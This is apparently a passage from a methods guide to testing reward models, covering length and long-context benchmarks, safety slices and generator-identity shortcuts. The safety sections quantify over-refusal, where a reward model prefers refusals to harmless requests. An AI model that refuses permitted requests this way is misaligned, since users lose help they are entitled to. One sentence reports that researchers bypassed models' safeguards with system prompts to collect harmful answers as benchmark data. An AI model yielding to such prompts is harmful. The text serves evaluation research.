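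A reward model can reasonably use length if it will only rank finished responses from a fixed source, but it should rely on length much less if it will train a policy. Fein and colleagues set a sensible standard for both uses: verbosity alone should not make a model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. Prompts that specify a length belong in a separate subset, because a 400-word response to a request for 50 words doesn't follow the instruction.

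### Long responses

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can judge long responses, which the results above don't show. Its prompts cover five tasks: answering open questions, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. More than 15 language models wrote the responses, and the benchmark excludes any shorter than 200 tokens. The remaining responses average about 3,000 tokens, and some exceed 30,000.

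For the four tasks without a checkable answer, GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them. The team then grouped a chosen response with three lower-scoring ones and kept the group only if Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the chosen response to each of the other three. The reasoning task uses pairs, labeled by whether the solution is correct. Guessing would therefore score 25% on each of the first four tasks and 50% on reasoning, or a little under a third overall.

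| Reward model | Overall | Questions | Documents | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.9 | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6 | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.4 | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 | 77.2 |
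| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 72.7 | 60.2 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 69.2 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 | 64.9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models do much worse on long responses than on ordinary ones. The last column, included for reference, gives that conclusion little support, because all six models score within 4 points of their result on RewardBench 2, which also mostly uses one correct response among four. The scores are far below those on the original RewardBench, where INF-ORM gets 95.1, but that test uses easier comparisons and only pairs.

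The Skywork model's score of 87.5 on open questions is odd. A larger model from the same family scores 85.9, but none of the other 20 models in the main results scores above 61.1. With a gap this large, the scoring and the training data should be checked before anyone attributes it to skill.

The chosen responses here are also longer on average in every task, from 5% longer in reasoning to 55% longer in answers from documents. Huang and colleagues reasonably argue that detail matters in long-form writing, but GPT-4o and Gemini may both prefer longer responses, and the labels would then reflect that preference. Publishing the length rule's accuracy for each task would show how well a model could score using length alone.

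### One error at different positions

To isolate the effect of length, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write a response to each of 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two otherwise identical versions of each response by inserting a single false statement or harmful phrase in the rejected version and a true or harmless counterpart at the same position in the chosen one. This kept the two versions close in length.

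Longer responses have more positions to test, one per 1,000 tokens. Each prompt therefore yields 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 pairs for each kind of error, so 100 prompts with two kinds of error yield 7,200 pairs.

GPT-4o, used as a judge, found most errors in responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as responses got longer. It was also less accurate on errors in the middle than on errors near the beginning or end. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which outputs a score, was much less sensitive to length but more accurate when the error came late. Huang and colleagues suggest that it learned to attend to the end because the two texts in a training pair start with the same prompt and differ only later. It also computes its score from its internal state at the last token, which may favour recent text.

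These results cover only one judge and one scorer, both from 2024, so they don't show that all judges weaken with length or that no scorers do. They do show why a single accuracy for "long responses" isn't enough. Anyone testing with planted errors should report accuracy by response length and by the position of the error, since a model that reads endings well could pass a test whose errors happen to come at the end.

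### Long contexts

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can check responses against a long context. Their first experiment used two tasks, answering questions about one document and reasoning over synthetic long texts. They sorted the comparisons into seven bands of context length up to 128,000 tokens (128K), with 150 in each band, and tested four judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

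At lengths under 1K tokens, most of the four judges did well, and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B was nearly perfect on document questions. At 4K tokens, all four judges scored below 50%. At 128K tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning task.

A score of 0% can't be the result of guessing. On 150 comparisons, even a coin toss would score between about 42% and 58% most of the time. Something other than weak judgement must have pushed the score down, and the results on the pairs of the full benchmark, which covers more tasks, offer several candidates:

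| Context length | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Gemma-2-27B-IT | Con-J-Qwen2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after LongRM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 57.9% | 74.9% | 44.0% | 65.4% | 53.9% | 60.3% |
| 8K | 49.0% | 59.7% | 13.6% | 55.0% | 48.2% | 51.8% |
| 16K | 57.5% | 44.5% | 0% | 27.4% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| 32K | 56.5% | 32.8% | 0% | 16.8% | 23.4% | 53.3% |
| 64K | 64.7% | 45.7% | 0% | 19.0% | 44.8% | 64.7% |
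| 128K | 80.9% | 36.5% | 0% | 0.8% | 25.2% | 87.0% |

Some inputs exceeded the models' context limits. Con-J, which has a native limit of 32K tokens, scored 0.8% at 128K. Gemma 2, which has a limit of 8K, scored 0% from 16K upwards. These are real failures for a developer who needs long contexts, but they result from a known limit rather than a gradual loss of judgement.

Output format explains more of the drop. Tang and colleagues read the judges' outputs and found that the judges often ignored the required format, ignored the context, or gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation. If an output without a usable verdict earns no point, a judge that gives a usable verdict half the time, and chooses it at random, scores about 25%.

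Reward models that output a score can't make formatting errors, and one of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Its accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each task, was about 72%, compared with 59% for Gemini and 54% for Llama-3.3-70B.

The mix of tasks also differs between the bands. Over the whole benchmark, including its ranking items, safety makes up 24% of the 4K band and none of the 128K band, while questions about a single document rise from 4% to 45%. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro is most accurate at 128K, when it would be least accurate there if only length mattered.

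The pairs also vary in difficulty because of how the rejected responses were made. Tang and colleagues made some of them by removing 4K to 32K tokens of context before a model wrote its answer, or by adding 4K to 8K tokens of distracting text. An answer written without the key passage may be obviously wrong, while one written with some distracting text may be nearly as good as the chosen response.

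The two sets of results disagree even at 4K tokens, where all four judges fell below 50% in the first experiment but Llama-3.3-70B scored 74.9% on the full benchmark. The results show that particular judges from 2024 and 2025, with particular prompts and tasks, often failed to return a correct verdict on long inputs. They don't support a general threshold at 4K tokens, and current models need to be tested separately.

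Training can fix much of this. LongRM, Tang and colleagues' method, first finds the passages that matter for a judgement and has a strong model judge the responses from those passages alone. It then pads the context back to full length and trains the reward model to give the same judgement. A second stage trains it to prefer verdicts that agree with their explanations. Qwen3-8B's average over the six bands rose from 38.4% to 62.1%, though its score on the original RewardBench fell from 81.5% to 78.1%.

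The padding step would also make a better test. A tester could keep the question, the key passage and both responses fixed, and add irrelevant text until the context reaches 1K, 4K, 16K, 64K and 128K tokens. Each length would have the same comparisons, so a drop in accuracy could only come from the added text and the length. The tester should also vary the position of the key passage, as in the planted-error test.

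### Counting tokens and flagging long inputs

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ between models, so one response can have 900 tokens for one model and 1,100 for another. Testers should use one tokenizer to assign comparisons to length bands, so that each band contains the same comparisons for every model. They should use each model's own tokenizer to check whether an input fits within that model's limit.

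Length bands that grow by a constant factor, such as 1K to 4K and 4K to 16K, work better than bands of equal width, because most test sets have many short inputs and a few very long ones. If a band has too few comparisons for a useful confidence interval, the tester should collect more or merge it with a neighbouring band before seeing the scores.

The check against the context-length limit has to count everything the model receives. For a scorer, that is the prompt, the context, one response and any formatting markers. A judge also needs room for its instructions, the second response, and the explanation and verdict it writes.

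Many programs cut inputs that are too long without warning, and the effect depends on which end they cut. Suppose a reward model accepts 8,192 tokens, and a comparison has an 8,000-token context and two 500-token responses. A program that cuts from the end leaves only the first 192 tokens of each response. If those tokens are the same in both responses, the model gets identical inputs and gives identical scores. A program that cuts from the beginning keeps both responses in full but may remove the part of the context that shows which is right. A sudden rise in tied scores at long lengths is a good sign that the program is cutting from the end.

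Each comparison's record should therefore include the two response lengths, the context length, the total input length, whether the total exceeds the model's limit, and whether the model returned a valid result. Here are invented results for a judge with a 32K limit:

| Input length | Comparisons | Over the limit | Valid verdicts | Accuracy on valid verdicts | Accuracy on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
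| Under 1K | 300 | 0 | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| 1K to 4K | 300 | 0 | 98% | 86% | 84% |
| 4K to 16K | 300 | 0 | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| 16K to 64K | 300 | 150 | 40% | 80% | 32% |

The second-to-last column suggests that most of the loss in the last column comes from missing verdicts, rather than from the judge losing its ability to compare responses. A stricter output format or some further training might fix the missing verdicts. This reading is uncertain because the judge may have returned valid verdicts mainly on the easier comparisons.

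Testers should report accuracy both on all comparisons and on only those within the reward model's context limit. Accuracy within the limit describes the model's judgement. If the developer plans to use the model on inputs of every length, they should expect the accuracy measured on all comparisons.

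## Safety comparisons by criterion

Refusing, like writing more, is a simple cue that can earn a reward model a high accuracy. Many safety comparisons pair a refusal with a full answer to a dangerous request, and a model that always scores refusals higher gets all of these right. But it gets harmless requests wrong, because a refusal is then the worse response. One safety score can mix three criteria:

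| Slice | Example | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A request for bomb-making instructions | The refusal |
| Respond | A question about killing an enemy in a video game | The helpful answer |
| Less harm | A request for a crash diet, with two full answers | The less harmful answer, such as one that warns of the dangers |

Over-refusal means preferring the refusal in a respond comparison. Suppose a test has 80 refuse comparisons and 20 respond comparisons. These three invented models get the same overall score:

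| Reward model | Refuse | Respond | Overall | Average of the two slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers refusals | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 75% | 100% | 80% | 87.5% |

The first model would be harmful in use. If a policy refuses a harmless request in 10% of its samples, 16 samples have an 81% chance of containing at least one refusal. With best-of-16 sampling, the first model would pick a refusal whenever there was one, so the system would refuse the request 81% of the time.

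### Refuse and respond slices in existing tests

The original RewardBench has both a refuse slice and a respond slice. Lambert and colleagues built the refuse slice from 100 dangerous requests, 100 offensive ones, 154 harmful prompts from XSTest, and 136 from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of questions that language models should decline. The respond slice has 250 XSTest prompts that contain alarming words but are harmless. Every comparison has equal weight in the safety score, so a reward model that always scores refusals higher gets 490 of 740 comparisons right, or 66.2%.

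*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) draws on the same collections and keeps 284 prompts that a model should refuse and 157 that it should answer. A reward model that always prefers refusals would score 64.4% if every prompt counted equally. For the prompts that should be answered, GPT-4o wrote both the helpful answers and the refusals, the latter under instructions to be over-cautious. For the prompts that should be refused, an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers. Each response comes in three styles, to test for style bias.

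The safety domain of RewardBench 2 appears to have no slice of prompts that a model should answer. Malik and colleagues adapted the domain from CoCoNot, a taxonomy of requests that a language model should not fully comply with. Its hand-checked labels come from rubrics, some of which accept a partial refusal. Each of the 450 prompts has one correct response, which is noncompliant, and three compliant ones. A reward model that always preferred noncompliance would therefore score 100%, so the domain can't detect over-refusal.

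### What one score reveals about over-refusal

Two 2026 comparisons of reward models, by Su and colleagues and by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, give one safety score per benchmark in their main results. That score still limits how badly a model can have done on the respond half. If *A* is the overall accuracy, and the test has *n_f* refuse and *n_s* respond comparisons, the lowest possible respond accuracy is

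$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{(1-A)(n_f+n_s)}{n_s}\right)$$

Su's judge, RM-OPD, scored 93.9% on RewardBench safety, which means 45 errors. Even if all 45 were among the 250 respond comparisons, it would have got 205 of those right, or 82%.

| Reward model | RewardBench safety | Lowest possible respond accuracy | RM-Bench safety | Lowest possible respond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-OPD (Qwen2.5-7B) | 93.9% | 82% | 96.8% | 91% |
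| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 64% | 93.9% | 83% |
| RubricRM-Qwen3-8B | 83.9% | 52% | 89.2% | 70% |
| RubricARM-Qwen3-8B | 59.3% | 0% | 62.3% | 0% |

RM-OPD can't be over-refusing much on these prompts, but RubricARM's scores provide almost no evidence about over-refusal. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 64.4% on RM-Bench safety, which is what a model would score by always preferring refusals. It would also get this score if it were 64.4% accurate on both the respond and refuse comparisons, or if it got every respond comparison and 45% of the refuse comparisons right.

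Judges can also lose points by declining to judge. Malik and colleagues note that commercial models' safety filters may have blocked some of their requests, and Zhou and colleagues found that judges sometimes gave neutral verdicts on harmful material. A safety subset therefore needs its own count of missing verdicts, and so do long inputs.

### Degrees of harm

RMB's harmlessness comparisons include pairs where both responses are safe but one is better. A flat refusal is enough when someone asks for help with a violent crime, but a response to someone who mentions self-harm should also show care. GPT-4 listed up to five features of a harmless response to each request, then scored the responses from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues dropped pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 or more.

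Finer distinctions are harder to label. In a check of 200 helpfulness and harmlessness pairs from each benchmark, human agreement on the harmlessness pairs was 78.0% for RMB and 89.1% for RewardBench. Lower accuracy on RMB may therefore come partly from its labels.

Su and colleagues' results show that a judge that improves at choosing between refusing and responding doesn't necessarily improve at these finer distinctions. They trained one judge on safety comparisons alone, including examples meant to prevent over-refusal, and then combined it with separate math and code judges into RM-OPD.

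| Safety comparisons from | Before training | Safety training only | RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 85.1% | 96.1% | 96.8% |
| RewardBench | 82.6% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| RewardBench 2 | 69.8% | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.0% | 70.9% | 72.1% |
| RMB | 78.4% | 79.0% | 73.9% |

Safety training raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points on the first three tests but by less than a point on RMB. RM-OPD then did worse on RMB than the untrained judge, even though its average over the five tests rose from 76.4% to 84.1%.

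### Slices by kind and severity of harm

RMB has 7,064 harmlessness pairs in 12 categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate, weapons, self-harm and sexual content. Zhou and colleagues found that six leading models from 2024 generally did well on non-violent crime and specialised advice, but all were weak on privacy and intellectual property. In the sex-related categories, some models scored above 70% and others below chance.

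When every model does badly on a category, the tester should check the labels before blaming the models. The tester should also be careful with small categories. RMB's 317 privacy pairs, for example, come from only 40 prompts.

Harms of the same kind can differ in severity. A privacy violation, for example, can mean revealing somebody's birthday or giving a stalker their address. Accuracy gives equal weight to a reward model's error whichever of these responses it wrongly prefers. PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset from Peking University, includes severity ratings as well as harm categories. Testers can use such ratings to group comparisons by the severity of the rejected response and report accuracy for each level.

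### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door without a key. One response gives full lock-picking instructions, and the other suggests calling a locksmith. The first is more helpful and the second is safer, so the comparison has no correct answer until the tester names a criterion.

PKU-SafeRLHF has a separate label for each criterion, so a tester can divide its comparisons into those where the labels agree and those where they conflict. On conflicting comparisons, every choice matches one label and contradicts the other, so accuracy shows only which criterion the model tends to follow.

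In this invented test, the labels agree on 600 comparisons and conflict on 400:

| Reward model | Accuracy where labels agree | Picks the more helpful response where they conflict | Accuracy on helpfulness labels | Accuracy on harmlessness labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows helpfulness | 90% | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| Mostly follows harmlessness | 90% | 10% | 58% | 90% |
| Follows each half the time | 90% | 50% | 74% | 74% |

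The last two columns average 74% for every model. Even a model that made no errors where the labels agree could average only 80%, because any model matches exactly one of the two labels when they conflict. A developer who wants one label per comparison needs a rule for conflicts, such as preferring the safe response when only one is safe and the more helpful one otherwise.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that reward models struggle to be both helpful and harmless. Among their top ten models, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57. But choosing models by overall score can produce a negative correlation by itself, because a model that is weak on one criterion must be strong on the other to make the top ten. Across all 19 models in their main results, pairwise accuracy on the two criteria has a correlation of about +0.70, partly because the weakest models are bad at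 both. Their benchmark, RMB, also uses different prompts for each criterion, so it doesn't test how a model handles a direct conflict between them.

### Whose policy defines the correct response

Even when a test names its criterion, people disagree about which requests a model should refuse. One RewardBench 2 prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response is to decline because of the risk of infection and scarring. Another developer might want the model to give the instructions, with advice on hygiene. RMB's categories of harm include erotica and specialised medical, legal and financial advice, but some products exist to provide these.

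One reply is to test only cases on which most people agree. Malik and colleagues did this by leaving out subjective and underspecified questions. They also left out requests beyond a model's input or output formats and requests that treat it as human. They found that the vast majority of recent language models already refuse in the way the taxonomy recommends, which suggests that developers broadly agree on the remaining cases, although users may not.

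That agreement also made wrong answers hard to find, so the team had to use models with weak safety training and bypass other models' safeguards with system prompts. The resulting answers may be more obviously harmful than the mistakes of a well-trained policy, which would make the test easier than real use.

The other reply is to write a policy and label the comparisons by it. A judge can then read the policy before deciding. To check that the judge follows the policy, a tester can present the same comparison under two policies that reverse the correct answer, such as one that allows the tattoo-gun guide and one that forbids it. A judge that ignores the policy and makes the same choice both times will score exactly 50%.

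Written criteria can also help in training. Su and colleagues gave explicit criteria to the judges that taught RM-OPD. For safety, these covered both harmful assistance and over-refusal. Accuracy rose in all three subjects, most in safety, though the judgements became longer. However, criteria that a judge writes for itself may not help. In the earlier experiment by Yue and colleagues, a judge that wrote its own rubric for each prompt lost 7 points on safety.

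The main objection to testing against a stated policy is that developers can write the policy to match what their model already does. Scores under different policies also aren't comparable. A public leaderboard should therefore use only cases where the correct response is widely agreed. Developers choosing a reward model for their own product should test it against their own policy, because the product will be trained to refuse when the reward model scores refusal higher.

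### Rare failures behind a 97% score

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's 96.7% on RewardBench 2 safety means about 15 errors in 450 prompts. The score doesn't show whether those errors are borderline cases or all involve the same serious harm. In this invented test, accuracy is lowest where errors matter most:

| Harm in the rejected response | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 700 | 99% |
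| Moderate | 250 | 96% |
| Severe | 50 | 80% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 97.3% |

The model fails on one in five severe comparisons, but there are only 50 of these, which is 5% of the test. Even if it got all 50 right, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would extend to about 7%.

Even at an error rate of 3.3%, a reward model that ranked 100,000 similar sets of responses would pick a wrong response about 3,300 times. The developer should read every error on the safety slice, sort the errors by kind and severity, and collect new comparisons that test for the most serious kind. The new set should include harmless requests on the same subject, so that a later version can't fix the errors only by preferring refusals.

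## Which model wrote the responses

A reward model can raise its accuracy by recognising which language model wrote each response. Most comparisons pair responses from two different models, called source models or generators. If the stronger generator wrote most of the chosen responses, a reward model that scores that generator's style higher will often be right, even if it can't judge the content. Scoring one generator's style higher doesn't help in best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, where one policy writes all the responses.

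### The identity-only baseline

The identity-only baseline shows how high a test score this habit could earn. It predicts each winner from the two generators' past results and never reads the prompt or the responses. To calculate it, a tester divides the comparisons into five parts, with all comparisons that share a prompt in the same part. For each part in turn, the tester counts how often each generator beat each rival in the other four parts, then predicts a win for the one with the better record. Here is one part of an invented test with three generators:

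| Generators | Record in the other four parts | Prediction | Correct in this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A won 70 of 100 | A | 18 of 25 |
| A and C | A won 85 of 100 | A | 21 of 25 |
| B and C | B won 60 of 100 | B | 14 of 25 |

The baseline gets 53 of 75 right, or 71%. A reward model that scores 72% has barely beaten a rule that reads nothing. It may still be judging content, because two models with the same accuracy can make very different errors:

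| Reward model | Usual winner won (53) | Usual winner lost (22) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 right (94%) | 4 right (18%) | 72% |
| Y | 38 right (72%) | 16 right (73%) | 72% |

Model X behaves much like the baseline. Model Y is about equally accurate whichever generator wrote the preferred response, so it must be using something in the responses other than which model wrote them.

When each pair of generators has only a few comparisons, the tester can use each generator's overall win rate instead. This rate is less noisy, but it depends on which other generators it was compared with.

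### Three video benchmarks

In an appendix to IsoVRBench, Li and colleagues ran the head-to-head version on three benchmarks of human preferences between generated videos. The generators in these benchmarks differ widely in quality. On VideoGen-RewardBench, the generators' win rates range from 16.8% for EasyAnimate v4 to 80.9% for Kling 1.5.

| Benchmark | Generators | Identity alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
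|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

The baseline that uses only the generators' identities beats VideoReward on all three benchmarks, although VideoReward has the highest average of the nine reward models on IsoVRBench. On VBench-2.0, every reward model falls at least 12 points short of the baseline. On GenAI-Bench, two reward models beat the baseline by more than 6 points, so they must be using information beyond the generators' names.

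A high baseline shows only that a reward model could score well by using the shortcut. There is some evidence that VideoReward does use it. Li and colleagues compared how often each VBench-2.0 generator wins according to people with how often it wins according to the scores of two reward models, VideoReward and IsoVRM-VR. IsoVRM-VR is VideoReward after further training on pairs that the team constructed.

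| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | Wins, human labels | Wins, VideoReward | Wins, IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | yes | 64.6% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| CogVideo | yes | 28.1% | 40.9% | 9.7% |
| Sora | no | 61.9% | 47.9% | 70.2% |
| HunyuanVideo | no | 47.6% | 41.1% | 42.9% |

VideoReward overrates the two generators in its training data and underrates the other two. This evidence is weak because, with only four generators, the pattern would arise by chance one time in eight, and VBench-2.0 uses a different version of Kling than the training data does.

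The last column is odd because IsoVRM-VR is more accurate than VideoReward on the full VBench-2.0 (63.5% against 56.3%), but its win rates are further from the human ones (12 points away on average, against 10 for VideoReward). A model can raise its pairwise accuracy by favouring the stronger generator more often than people do. If people prefer one generator to another 70% of the time, a model that always picks the preferred one scores 70%, while a model that picks it in a random 70% of comparisons scores 58%. Some of IsoVRM-VR's gain may therefore come from favouring the stronger generators more consistently.

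### The EmoPrefer audit

In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked how judges behave when the label contradicts the generators' records. They audited EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which a judge sees a video clip and two written descriptions of the emotions in it, then predicts which description a person found more accurate. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and each comparison pairs two different models. The main release has 1,625 comparisons, excluding ties.

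The team fitted simple statistical models that used only the lengths of the two descriptions, the generators' names, or both. They compared these with 7-billion-parameter judges, most of them trained on EmoPrefer's labels. The scores are weighted F1, which balances performance on comparisons that the first description won and those that the second won. Weighted F1 differs from accuracy, but guessing scores about 50 on both.

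| Predictor | All 1,625 | Similar length (310) | Label contradicts the record (552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Identity only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and identity | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Trained judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Trained judge, text, 12 video frames and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Trained judge that explains its choice first | 59.7 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
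| Untrained judge (Qwen2.5-Omni) | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

A predictor that uses only the descriptions' lengths and which models wrote them scores 65.8, one point below the trained judge that is given the clip's video and audio. The text-only judge does just as well as that trained judge, although it can't check a description against the video. Length explains little of this, because model identity alone scores 65.5 and the pattern holds when the two descriptions are of similar length.

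The last column covers comparisons in which the person chose the description from the generator with the lower win rate. The trained judges' accuracy on these is between 20% and 42%, which is worse than guessing. The text-only judge picked the description from the generator with the higher win rate in 79.7% of them, and the judge with video and sound did so in 73.0%.

The judges never saw the generators' names, but the wording of a description was enough to identify its generator. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in each description, and it identified the right generator 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. When they shuffled the names at random and refitted the identity-only model, its score fell from 65.5 to 47.3, which shows that its success depends on matching each description to the generator that wrote it.

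Yang and colleagues trained a text reward model with separate scores for content, length and identity, and penalised any correlation between the content score and the other two. The content score alone reached 50.5. Either the labels contain little besides length and identity that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn, or the penalty also removed real differences in quality between generators. They acknowledge the second possibility.

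The labels may also be noisy, since each came from one person. An earlier EmoPrefer release has unanimous labels from three people, but it can't resolve this uncertainty because it has only two generators, length alone and generator identity alone each score 79.7, and only one of its 563 comparisons has descriptions of similar length.

### Evidence from text

Both audits concern video tasks, so their percentages don't apply to text benchmarks. But anyone with the labels and the name of the model behind each response can compute the same baseline for a text benchmark, and makers of text benchmarks should publish it beside their other baselines. The results below are for related biases in text reward models.

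Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favour responses from the language model they were built from. They used reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen to rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each of the three groups ranked responses from its own base model, or a closely related model, higher than the other groups did. All the reward models ranked the same responses, so differences in response quality can't explain this. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the team separated the reward models by training data.

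This lean can skew a test's results. If Llama wrote most of the chosen responses, reward models built on Llama will have slightly higher accuracy than they should, and if it wrote most of the rejected ones, slightly lower. This is one reason RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models.

The same benchmark also provides evidence that the confound can be small. In trials for its Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues compared versions in which one model wrote all four responses to a prompt with versions that mixed responses from different models. If recognising the writer helped much, the mixed versions should have been easier, but the team found no clear difference in difficulty. Reward models' scores on the different versions also had correlations above 0.85. The confound could be larger in the Safety domain, because models with weak safety training probably wrote many of its wrong answers.

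### Reward models that overrate one generator

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, measured whether a reward model overrates a generator compared with how people rate it. They call this model preference bias. Their yardstick is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, which converts a difference in ratings into an expected win rate. For a generator *O* and a reference model *R*,

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\text{Elo}_R-\text{Elo}_O)/400}}$$

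A generator rated 70 points below the reference should win about 40% of the time. The team then calculated $\hat P$, the average probability of a win that the reward model's own scores imply, and combined the two in a mismatch degree:

$$\text{mismatch} = \frac{|\hat P-P|}{\max(P,\,1-P)}$$

The mismatch is 0 when the reward model agrees with the ratings and 1 when it is as far from them as possible. If the scores gave the weaker generator an 85% win rate, the mismatch would be 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75.

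The largest mismatch came from comparing gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preferences, with GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues tried to correct it in five reward models. They added a constant to Gemma's scores until its win rate matched the ratings, used the shifted scores to relabel pairs of responses to 20,000 prompts, and trained each reward model further on the new labels. As a control, they trained each reward model on the original labels.

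| Reward model | Mismatch | RM-Bench, original | RM-Bench, control | RM-Bench, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7b-0613 | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

The Skywork model was the most accurate of the five before correction but also had the worst mismatch, so good benchmark accuracy does not show that a model is free of this bias. The fair measure of the correction is the difference between the last two columns, which ranges from 0 to 1.5 points.

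The correction also seems to have overshot on style. Emojis were 2.38 times as common in chosen responses as in rejected ones under the original labels, and 0.61 times as common under the corrected labels. A ratio of 1 would be neutral. The correction applies a single constant to everything Gemma writes, so it lowers the scores of good responses along with overrated ones. Elo ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they come from other prompts and from voters who may like the same formatting.

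### Formats that give away the source

Wang and colleagues, who made HelpSteer3-Preference, found that in RewardBench's maths comparisons the chosen solutions put the final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model can use this formatting difference to pick the right solution without checking any maths.

Wang and colleagues describe a second artefact, in the labels. GPT-4 decided which response was better for some prompts in the Chat Hard category, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, whatever the merits of the responses. They concluded that RewardBench was no longer relevant for the best reward models, partly because of these artefacts and partly because top scores had passed 95%. These are fair reasons to stop using it to rank leading models. However, the artefacts affect only some of the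 comparisons, so a low score on the others is still informative.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a habit like this reveals. They studied training data for DPO in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. If a share *p_c* of the chosen responses and *p_r* of the rejected ones have some feature, such as bullet points, the accuracy from looking only at that feature is

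$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. In RewardBench's maths comparisons, one answer format appears in all the responses from one source and none from the other, so format alone identifies the chosen response 100% of the time.

Adding more generators weakens such clues, because the model that uses more bullet points wins in some pairs and loses in others. The clues remain, though, if stronger models tend to share a style. VideoGen-RewardBench has 12 generators, and the generators' identities still predict 77% of its labels.

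### Slices by generator

A report should include a table with a row for every pair of generators. Here is an invented one, in which generators A, B and C contributed to the reward model's training data and D did not:

| Generators | Comparisons | Identity-only baseline | Reward model | When the usual winner won | When it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 200 | 70% | 76% | 90% of 140 | 43% of 60 |
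| A and C | 200 | 85% | 87% | 95% of 170 | 40% of 30 |
| B and C | 200 | 60% | 70% | 85% of 120 | 48% of 80 |
| D and any other | 200 | 75% | 58% | 56% of 150 | 64% of 50 |
| Same generator twice | 200 | 50% | 62% | | |
| **All** | 1,000 | 68% | 71% | 82% of 580 | 49% of 220 |

**Same-generator pairs** are the closest of these slices to training or best-of-N sampling, although testing on the policy's own outputs is closer still. This reward model scores 62% on them, well below its overall 71%. The ranking of reward models can also change. On the IsoVRBench pairs in which a weaker generator made the worse video, PickScore averages 81.3% and VideoReward 72.1%. When the worse video is the better one with its segments shuffled, PickScore scores 45.0% and VideoReward 60.8%. Many datasets have no same-generator pairs. HelpSteer3-Preference, for instance, always paired responses from different models.

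The last column covers **pairs in which the usually weaker generator wins**. The baseline scores 0% on these pairs by definition, so a reward model that relies on the generator's identity scores poorly on them. Such pairs can be scarce (there are only 30 for A and C), and testers may need to collect more.

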